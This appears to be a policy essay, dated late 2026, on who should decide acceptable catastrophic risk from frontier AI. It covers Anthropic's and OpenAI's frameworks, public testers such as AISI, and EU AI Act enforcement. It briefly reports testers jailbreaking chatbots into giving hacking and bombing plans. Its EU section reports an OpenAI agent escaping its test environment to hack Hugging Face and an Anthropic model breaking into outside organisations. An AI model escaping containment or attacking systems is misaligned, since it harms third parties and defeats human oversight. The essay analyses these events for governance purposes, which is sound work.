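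Readers cannot check most of this evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable if faster AI development is dangerous. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Unlike Buchanan and Keohane's used-car seller, who does not let a mechanic inspect the car, Anthropic let METR examine the evidence, but it decided how much of that evidence the public could read.

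### A safety threshold announced to investors

The threshold for automated research exists because AI that speeds up AI development could bring every other danger sooner, before safeguards are ready. Under the policy, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also declare the threshold met if it observes or expects progress at double the normal pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If the effective computing power used for training grows ninefold in a normal year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double pace.

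Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26. It devoted 93 of the document's 335 pages to risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). On November 2 it added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it said that its newest released model did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that it had determined "that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

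*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions and reports finding no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. People who followed the company's safety work therefore had to learn of the decision from a document written for investors. An investor who dislikes the risk can decline to buy shares, but everyone else is exposed to it anyway.

The policy does not require Anthropic to stop once it meets the threshold. It requires the company to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of important AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically and make stronger attempts to break its own safeguards. Risk Reports must describe progress on all of this work and undergo outside review. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more.

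Anthropic commits to delaying a model this capable in only two situations. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the public might most want someone to slow down. Anthropic may still choose to pause, and on November 30 Amodei announced a delay to the company's next training run.

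Anthropic has also changed the threshold itself. An earlier version of its policy set a lower one, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then have to publish an argument that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its latest model had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it rewrote the policy and removed the threshold. Nothing in the policy shows that the difficulty caused the change, but Anthropic could not have removed a limit set by a regulator.

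The November decision is evidence on the other side, because Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast when it could have waited for firmer evidence. Williams and Freund offer a partial explanation. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could force an expensive upgrade or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to admit it. Now that crossing one has milder consequences for the company, it can be more candid, but admitting it also protects the public less.

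The Future of Life Institute accused Anthropic of hypocrisy in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that Anthropic warns the public about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as a "competitive advantage". The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, called on Anthropic to stop pursuing such AI and to push for laws that would make its competitors stop too. Both men had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter also signed by the psychologist Steven Pinker and the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart.

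The institute campaigns against this kind of development, and its account leaves out Anthropic's reasons for thinking that pausing alone would fail. But the prospectus supports the charge of a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz reads it as Anthropic telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over more of its research. The executives who judge whether that research is safe enough would therefore put the business at risk by stopping it. Some employees share the concern about the industry. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when the researcher resigned in September, important colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning.

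### The argument from marginal risk

Anthropic's case for continuing when competitors are careless has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The danger to the public depends on what all developers do together.
2. If a careful developer stops, less careful ones will carry on and set the pace.
3. A developer that stops loses its ability to do safety research and to promote the public benefit.
4. A lone pause could therefore leave the public in more danger than if the careful developer had continued.

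Anthropic wrote in July that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

The first premise is sound, but it creates a problem for any company that judges only the risk it adds. Suppose that five developers each offer a model that could help terrorists start a pandemic, and that the chance of an attack is 3 percent as long as at least one of the models is available. If one developer withdraws its model, terrorists can use another, so the chance stays at 3 percent. Each developer can therefore truthfully report that its marginal risk is zero, and none has to justify the 3 percent risk, even though it would disappear if all five withdrew.

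The example also supports Anthropic's argument. A developer that withdraws alone gives up income and influence without making anyone safer. Williams and Freund, who at first reacted negatively to the new policy, accept that this collective action problem is real. They think it is better for Anthropic to drop a promise openly than to leave one in place that it would not honour.

The second premise is weaker, because it treats competitors' behaviour as fixed. The August report describes how Anthropic's progress speeds up other developers. If Anthropic's next model would lead a competitor to release its own six months earlier, the extra danger from that earlier release is part of Anthropic's marginal risk, even though the competitor makes the release. A pause could also slow others down. Williams and Freund argue that it would be a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and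 might prompt governments to act. A Risk Report that called the danger unacceptable but justified continuing would attract less attention.

The third premise is plausible, since some safety research requires access to the most advanced models. But a company could stop releasing or enlarging its models and still study the ones it has. How much a pause would set back its safety research depends on how long the pause lasted and how quickly its competitors advanced. The company makes that estimate itself, and it would lose revenue if it paused.

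Even if all three premises are true, they show only that continuing may be a company's best choice, not that the company has the right to impose the total risk. In the example, only someone with authority over all five developers could decide whether the public should bear the 3 percent. Anthropic similarly writes in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which of their arguments for safety are adequate. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards, so that developers cannot benefit from the weakest.

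That position excuses Anthropic under Buchanan and Keohane's exception for deficient institutions only if the company works toward a regulator that could overrule it. Williams and Freund judged in March 2026 that Anthropic's efforts lagged behind what its own reasoning required.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI rewrote its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. That version covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It aims to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of casualties or economic damage on a similar scale.

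OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model with "Critical" capability could create new ones. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it requires them during development. This standard is closer to Anthropic's old ceiling than to its new weighing of risk and benefit, though it doesn't put a number on acceptable risk either.

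OpenAI's staff test the model and describe its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. As at Anthropic, everyone with a formal say belongs to the company or its governing bodies.

These thresholds can delay a product. Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. A company's private limit can therefore protect the public as long as the company chooses to keep it.

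OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI's own conditions require it to confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

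These conditions are stricter than a general permission to match competitors, and the duty to announce the change would at least alert governments. But they still make OpenAI's limit depend on what the least careful company does. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 percent of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 60 percent. OpenAI could argue that terrorists will now use the competitor's model, and lower its own standard to 70 percent while remaining the more careful of the two. If the competitor then raised its own rate above 70 percent, OpenAI's model would become the easier one to misuse.

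### Who decides which harms are catastrophic

In October 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the world should accept "some bad things" from AI, but not catastrophic risk. Societies accept some harm from useful technologies such as cars, and a rule against any harm from AI would also prevent its benefits. The exclusion matters because later gains cannot make up for an irreversible loss.

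Current definitions of catastrophic harm differ widely. If criminals used an AI model to attack hospital computers and 900 patients died, developers might classify the attack differently. California's law on frontier AI counts a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and xAI's threshold is 100 deaths. Under OpenAI's definition, the attack might not even be severe, because it killed hundreds of people rather than thousands. Anthropic, whose examples are threats to human existence and to global systems, might not call it catastrophic either. A company that promises to exclude catastrophic risk but writes its own definition can still accept a harm that counts as a catastrophe under the law.

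Developers also cannot easily predict how far a harm will spread. A cyberattack meant for one hospital may disable a whole health service, and a pathogen may infect ten people or ten million. A developer that classifies such a risk as limited may be wrong, as Boeing was about MCAS. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who would suffer from a mistake have no part in that classification.

Amodei has acknowledged this lack of public authority. In a November 2025 interview on CBS's *60 Minutes*, he said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. When Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," and gave that as one reason he had always called for regulation.

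## The argument that no public body is yet competent to decide

A developer can admit that nobody elected it and still argue that nobody else could do the job yet. Unlike the argument about careless competitors, this defence would work even for a company that had no competitors, as long as it understood its models much better than any government did. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

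1. Setting a sound limit on catastrophic risk takes detailed knowledge of what AI models can do and how well their safeguards work.
2. Developers hold most of that knowledge, and public bodies hold little of it.
3. Legislation is slower than the technology, so a rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect.
4. A badly chosen limit does harm, because it can block useful models and still miss the worst dangers.
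5. Developers must therefore decide for now.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei used much of this reasoning to explain why Anthropic at first sought only transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, the company could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. He argued that laws written then could easily have created pointless work and missed the main risks. Anthropic therefore backed laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Lawmakers could later use the disclosures to aim stricter rules.

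Amodei drew on Anthropic's experience with its own safety framework. He wrote that if a company sets itself rigid requirements for future models, those that matter little may take up 95 percent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are left out. A statute is much harder to revise than a company's own policy.

People outside the companies have made similar points. Amodei cites the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central authorities lack the scattered information they would need to make good economic decisions. He also cites the dilemma named after David Collingridge, who wrote in 1980 that a technology's effects are hard to foresee while the technology is still easy to control, and that it is hard to control once its effects are obvious. Koessler and colleagues stress that current risk estimates are unreliable, which is another reason not to write a probability into law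 too soon.

### What public bodies can already do

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public because of the model's hacking abilities. AISI was the only government body outside the United States that received access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

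The AI Security Institute (AISI) also compares different developers' models. It found that recent open models, which anyone can download, are about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Anyone deciding how much a closed model's safeguards are worth needs to know the size of this gap, because attackers can switch to an open model once one catches up.

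But AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call the institute highly effective but warn that it relies on developers' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI because it wanted to make sure US systems were secure first (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). The administration dropped the request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models, although the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches".

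AISI also cannot say how likely a catastrophe is. In November it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If AISI is right, developers lack that evidence too.

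The American testing centre is much weaker. The Biden administration announced it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the department's plan to make it industry's main government contact for testing. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House.

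The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 it lost a new director within days of hiring him, and his replacement resigned after a few months. It has also stopped publishing its research. It had shown that it could do such work in 2025, when it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, called for it to resume publishing, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The same month, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

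The European Union's AI Office has the legal powers that AISI lacks. It is part of the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but that number includes lawyers, economists and administrators. The staff also have to promote AI as well as regulate it.

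Some outside evaluations depend on access to a company's internal evidence. METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research because the company gave it that access. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports that METR later found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, also describes a test that needed no special access. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, posed as attackers and got four leading chatbots to produce usable plans for a bombing and for attacking the power grid, in under 12 hours each time.

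The second premise is therefore only partly true. Public bodies can find dangerous abilities and broken safeguards that developers missed. But they know less than developers about how models are made, and only the EU's office can demand that information. Nobody can yet estimate the chance of a catastrophe with much confidence, and a developer's estimate can rest on a plain mistake, as Anthropic's did when its biological-weapons filters were off for contractors.

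### Why knowledge does not confer the right to decide

Even if developers knew far more than any government, that would not mean they should set the limit. In the Canvey Island case, specialists estimated the risk of an explosion, and ministers decided whether residents should live with it. Poor estimates did not force the US government to leave decisions about nuclear reactors to the industry. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors for years before anyone could calculate the risk of a whole plant.

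A developer could correctly reply that acceptable risk depends partly on the cost of making a model safer, which the developer knows best. But the developer can tell a public body what a safeguard costs and let outsiders check the figure. British nuclear operators must do something similar when they argue that a safety measure is not reasonably practicable.

The lack of a competent authority also does not give whoever happens to be present the right to decide. Suppose a town's only building inspector retires and the council needs two years to find another. A builder wants to put up a tower beside a school and understands the design better than anyone else in town. Neither the vacancy nor this expertise gives the builder the right to decide what chance of collapse the children must live with, and the council could make the builder wait until it has a new inspector.

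If no inspector is competent to assess a tower, one could conclude either that the builder should decide or that construction should wait. The developers' argument has the same gap between its fourth premise and its conclusion. To close it, they need to show that waiting would be worse, for example because sick people would go without new medicines or because less careful companies would continue developing AI. Those may be good reasons, but the argument would then depend on them rather than on who is competent.

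Developers can answer that they need no special right, because the law lets people do what it does not forbid. That describes American law fairly well. Center for AI Policy's *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* (2024) objected that nobody in the US government could stop a company from releasing an unsafe model. But being legally free to act does not give a company the right to endanger others. Ford, for example, was legally free to sell a car with a weak fuel tank before a federal standard covered it.

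### Who made the gap

Companies know more than public bodies partly because of choices that companies and governments have made. Companies keep their training methods secret, partly to protect their business and partly because publishing the methods could help careless developers. Neither reason prevents them from giving a public laboratory confidential access to those methods.

Low salaries are another cause of the shortage of expertise. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reports that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Paying 100 specialists £1 million each would cost £100 million a year, or about $133 million. That is more than AISI's current budget but about 6 percent of the $2.1 billion that, according to Kornbluh, the US Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. Governments could therefore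 afford much more expertise than they have. Legislators, not developers, are responsible for most of that shortfall, and Britain has begun to reduce it. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI another £120 million.

Industry has also lobbied against regulation. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy should have the keys*, compares the claim that AI is too new and complicated for government with Uber's claim that it did not employ drivers and Airbnb's claim that it was not a hotel. The comparison is only partly fair, because testing a frontier model is much harder for officials than understanding what Uber did. But a company that helped keep regulators weak cannot fairly cite that weakness as a reason to decide in their place.

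### Two replies

Defenders of the developers can reply that someone has to decide in the meantime. When a company finishes a model and no law covers its release, the company must still either release it or hold it back, and telling the company that it has no right to decide does not help it choose.

Defenders of this argument can also reply that a weak or politicised agency might do worse. Passengers could reasonably take the FAA's certificate as evidence that the 737 MAX was safe, but the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments. An AI regulator that approved models without understanding them could give the public similar false confidence and give the developer a defence in court.

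The American centre shows how politics can interfere. ABC News reports that its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, and that critics fear the administration might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think the move could bring the centre more attention and money. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the administration was already dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials with that power could reward their allies. Kornbluh adds that the Supreme Court has let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will, so she wants Congress to write specific duties and deadlines into law, making less depend on who runs the agency.

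These dangers are good reasons to design a regulator carefully, but weaker reasons to prefer a company, which has its own conflicts of interest. Amodei himself worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". Voters and legislators can reform a bad agency, as Congress tried to do after the MAX crashes, while people outside a company cannot rewrite its safety framework.

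Britain faced a shortage of public expertise in the Industrial Revolution. According to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), Parliament passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate of four people to cover thousands of mills, which Narayan, Britain's AI minister, concedes was too few. The example supports the developers' point that law without expertise accomplishes little. But Parliament responded by hiring inspectors, and it did not leave mill owners to decide how long children should work while the inspectorate was too small.

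### Authority that lasts only as long as the need

If a decision cannot wait and no public body can make it, a developer may have provisional authority, which lasts only until a proper authority can take over. Roman law had a similar rule for people who looked after an absent neighbour's property without being asked. Someone who repaired a neighbour's storm-damaged roof could claim the cost, but he had to act in the owner's interest and account for what he had done, and he gained no right to the house.

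The comparison is generous to developers, because the neighbour did not cause the storm that damaged the roof, whereas a developer creates the risk that it then has to judge. Necessity therefore justifies less of what a developer does. A company must respond at once if it discovers a dangerous ability in a model already in use, but it can usually postpone a training run planned for next year.

A developer with provisional authority must at least publish its reasons, share information with public bodies, help build the authority that will replace it, and hand over when that authority is ready. These conditions follow from Buchanan and Keohane's exception for flawed institutions, which applies only if they are willing to correct their shortcomings.

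Anthropic does fairly well at publishing its reasons. It explains why it thinks its models' benefits justify their risks, and Kornbluh quotes its warning to investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". But it redacts much of the evidence. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 company frameworks in 2025, and none documented how the company had chosen its risk tolerance.

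The record on sharing information is mixed. The leading companies let AISI test models before release, though no law requires it, and AISI says they try to fix the faults it finds. But this access depends on the companies' consent. When the White House asked in September for models to be held back, Anthropic declined to submit one to AISI for the second time in a month, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. It is hard to blame a company for heeding its own government, but a legal duty to share models with AISI would have made refusal harder.

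Developers' lobbying shows how far they have helped to create a public body that could take over this decision from them. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risk, arguing that such rules should be federal. In March 2025, it asked the White House to shield developers from state laws, although no federal regulator existed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also became a major funder of Leading the Future, a political group formed that year to oppose strict state regulation. More recently, OpenAI asked policymakers to give the federal testing centre more money and support, ABC News reported. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, also asked for the centre to have the resources it needs, but praised the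 testing for being voluntary, according to CIO Dive. More funding would help the centre learn more, but it still could not block a release without the power to compel developers.

Anthropic's record is better but includes a long delay. In 2024 it asked California to narrow the power SB 1047 would give the state to sue developers before any harm occurred. Legislators removed most of that power, along with a planned state office for frontier models, and Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. Anthropic backed transparency laws the following year, and in June 2026 Amodei called for a regulator with the power to block dangerous models and promised substantial money to support the company's proposals.

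Amodei explains the delay by saying that nobody yet knew what the rules should contain. That is a reason to postpone detailed rules, but not to postpone hiring experts or giving them a legal right to inspect models. Britain founded AISI without first deciding what risk was acceptable, and its staff have been learning ever since. If legislation takes years, as the third premise holds, work on building an authority should have started early. Collingridge's dilemma also supports starting early, because a technology becomes harder to control while everyone waits for better evidence.

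Anthropic's support for regulation may also serve its interests. Ojha, in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, notes that large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones, but thinks Amodei is sincere because he made the same case for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead. Ojha also points out that a company's assurance that it has run its own tests "is not a regulatory regime". A self-interested proposal can still help create a legitimate regulator, provided the company does not set the risk limit.

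Developers have also given public bodies direct help. OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new British laboratory working on biological threats up to £200 million in credits to use their models. But the laboratory will not regulate the two companies, and it will depend on their products.

The last condition, giving way, is the hardest to check in advance because no public body has yet taken over the decision. A developer that may judge for itself when a regulator is competent can keep its provisional authority indefinitely, so someone else has to make that judgment. Burnham has offered a modest first test of whether developers will give way. He asked them to be open about risks and to let independent experts check how they manage those risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), and AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before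 the next G20 meeting. Developers will then have to decide whether to accept standards that they did not write and that no law yet requires them to follow.

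## The European Union: the developer proposes its criteria and the AI Office reviews them

Britain can only ask developers to accept standards they did not write, but the European Union (EU) has a law, the AI Act, which requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce the largest risks. A public agency, the AI Office, can order changes. Each company still proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The EU's arrangement is the closest so far to ratification, in which a public authority must formally approve those criteria, but the AI Office can let a company's criteria stand without approving them.

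### What the Act requires

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the definition, which covers risks that are specific to the most powerful models, could spread widely and could significantly affect the EU market, including through harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. This is broader than catastrophic risk. It would cover a model that helped start a pandemic, and might also cover one that spread discrimination across Europe's job market.

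The AI Act requires these providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" (RGPD, *Article 55*), but it sets no limit on how much risk may remain. A company that cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 has mitigated the risk, but the article gives no way to tell whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, and companies and civil society commented. Signing is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Under *Article 55*, a company that does not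 adhere to the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

### From the company's criteria to the AI Office

The text of the chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out five steps.

1. The company defines its criteria. For each systemic risk it sets measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities.
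2. It justifies them, explaining how its use of the tiers "ensures" that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
3. It tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and compares the result with its criteria. It must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed an ability or a safeguard fails.
4. It decides whether to go ahead with development, release or use. It may do so only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the risks again, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary.
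5. It reports to the AI Office, giving a "detailed justification" for accepting the risks and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

The company makes the judgment at each of the first four steps. Suppose it decides that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon is acceptable if filters stop 99 percent of dangerous requests. If 1,000 people a year made one such request each, ten would get help, compared with one if the filters stopped 99.9 percent. The company has to defend its choice of 99 percent, but the Code sets no standard for whether ten is too many. It also lets companies express their estimates in words such as "moderate", so the AI Office may never receive a probability to dispute.

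The chapter does not mention benefits among the things that the tiers may take into account, but Anthropic's own policy now weighs a model's benefits against its risks. The AI Office could therefore ask whether a signatory may call a risk acceptable because the model is useful. The Code does make one allowance for marginal risk, by exempting a model from the chapter's security rules if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

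The AI Office has little time to object before a release. A company must settle its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market and submit it within five business days of settling it, which may leave the office about a week to review it. The report on the model itself is due only by the day of release. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, although an interim version with the justification is still due without delay.

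### If the criteria are too loose

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the AI Office strong powers to investigate. The Office can demand a model's source code and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It can require all the access that the company's own employees have, and make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the evaluation. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It can also require safeguards, order a recall or impose a fine, as the Act and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) set out.

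The Commission can require safeguards without showing that a company has broken the Act if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, and it can restrict or recall a model where necessary. But the Act sets no risk level at which a concern becomes that serious. The urgent measure requires a preliminary finding that the company broke the Act, and a fine for loose criteria would require proof of a breach. The AI Office would then have to argue that the criteria were not "appropriate", or that the company's framework fell short of what the Code calls the "state of the art". The second argument works best against a company that lags behind its competitors. If five developers stop 99.9 percent of dangerous requests and a sixth stops 99 percent, the office can cite the other five as evidence. But it has no better practice to cite if all six stop 99 percent,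 even if that rate leaves the public in serious danger.

One of the Act's procedures could produce something like ratification. During a dialogue with the Commission, a company can offer to take specific measures against a systemic risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding. If the offer included a limit on risk, a public authority would have formally adopted a level that a company proposed. But the limit would bind only that company, which would have proposed it under threat of enforcement.

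### The first four months

These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties. Amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed other parts of the Act. Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 if the system is part of a regulated product, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). While the amendments were still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

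On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies received them, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

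OpenAI and Anthropic have since faced closer scrutiny. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission has also asked how the two companies changed their risk assessment in response to the incidents. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission, however, said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

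By early December 2026 the Commission had not publicly challenged any company's criteria for acceptable risk. The questions it is known to have asked are about how companies contain, test and monitor their models. If the Commission found that OpenAI's test environment was too weak, it would still not have decided how much risk OpenAI may accept once the environment works.

The two cases may also show how early the AI Office can step in. The Act exempts research and testing before release, and some lawyers think this exemption applies to both incidents. But Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development". If the lawyers are right, the office can review the risk a company accepts when it releases a model but not the risk it accepts while training and testing it, which is when the Hugging Face attack happened.

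### Who should judge acceptability under the Act

Legal scholars began arguing before the Act was final about its rules for high-risk systems, which require that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable" but do not specify who judges it. Their arguments apply at least as well to general-purpose models, where Article 55 does not mention acceptability.

In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino criticised the Commission's original proposal, which told companies to reduce risks "as far as possible". Read strictly, that duty has no end, because a company can nearly always run another test or add another filter. They preferred the European Parliament's draft, under which the remaining risk had to be "reasonably" judged acceptable, though the final Act left that word out. Their idea of reasonableness came partly from negligence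 law, in which courts weigh the burden of a precaution against how likely and how severe the harm was. They also held that such judgments need civic legitimacy, meaning detailed guidance or involvement from regulators and real input from the people affected.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt worried about who would answer the moral questions the Act leaves open. Their paper *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (2024) argues that the private European bodies that write technical standards for the Act would lack democratic legitimacy if they answered these questions themselves, because standard-setting is technical work that tends to exclude the public. If these bodies only recorded whatever consensus they could find, the hard questions would pass to developers and users. The paper proposes standards that require companies to test their systems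 and disclose the results, so that people with legitimate authority can decide locally.

Both proposals work better for ordinary products than for catastrophic risk. A hospital can read a disclosure about diagnostic software and decide not to buy it, but no hospital or city can opt everyone else out of the risk of a pandemic. In negligence law, a court usually decides what was reasonable after someone has been hurt, as the jury did in Grimshaw's case against Ford. For an irreversible harm, a regulator would have to define what is reasonable beforehand. The Code adopts part of each proposal by requiring companies to give reasons and disclose them to the AI Office. It does not include the detailed guidance on acceptability that Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted, and it does not require a public body to make the decision.

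The standards bodies could gain more influence. Once a European standard covers the duties in Article 55, a company that follows the standard will be legally presumed to comply with them. If the standard contained a risk limit, a private committee would in effect have set that limit.

### The five tests

The European Parliament and the member states' governments voted for the Act, so the AI Office has a better mandate than any developer. But no elected body has voted on a level of risk. Parliament required companies to mitigate risk, the Commission appointed experts to write a Code explaining how, and the experts told each company to write its own criteria. Parliament's negotiators could only lobby over the result. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei (2025) and other negotiators of the Act urged the Commission to reject a weak Code.

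Elected bodies often let agencies set the acceptable level of risk. Congress asked for "adequate protection" from nuclear accidents and left the numbers to the regulator. Agency review can therefore be enough if the agency adopts a level and the legislature can overrule it. The American nuclear regulator has published its level, but the AI Office has not. One company could accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe and another 1 in 1,000, without the office objecting to either. The Commission can already change the computing threshold that identifies models with systemic risk, but Parliament or the member states can block the change. Legislators could amend the Act so that the Commission proposed a risk limit through the same procedure.

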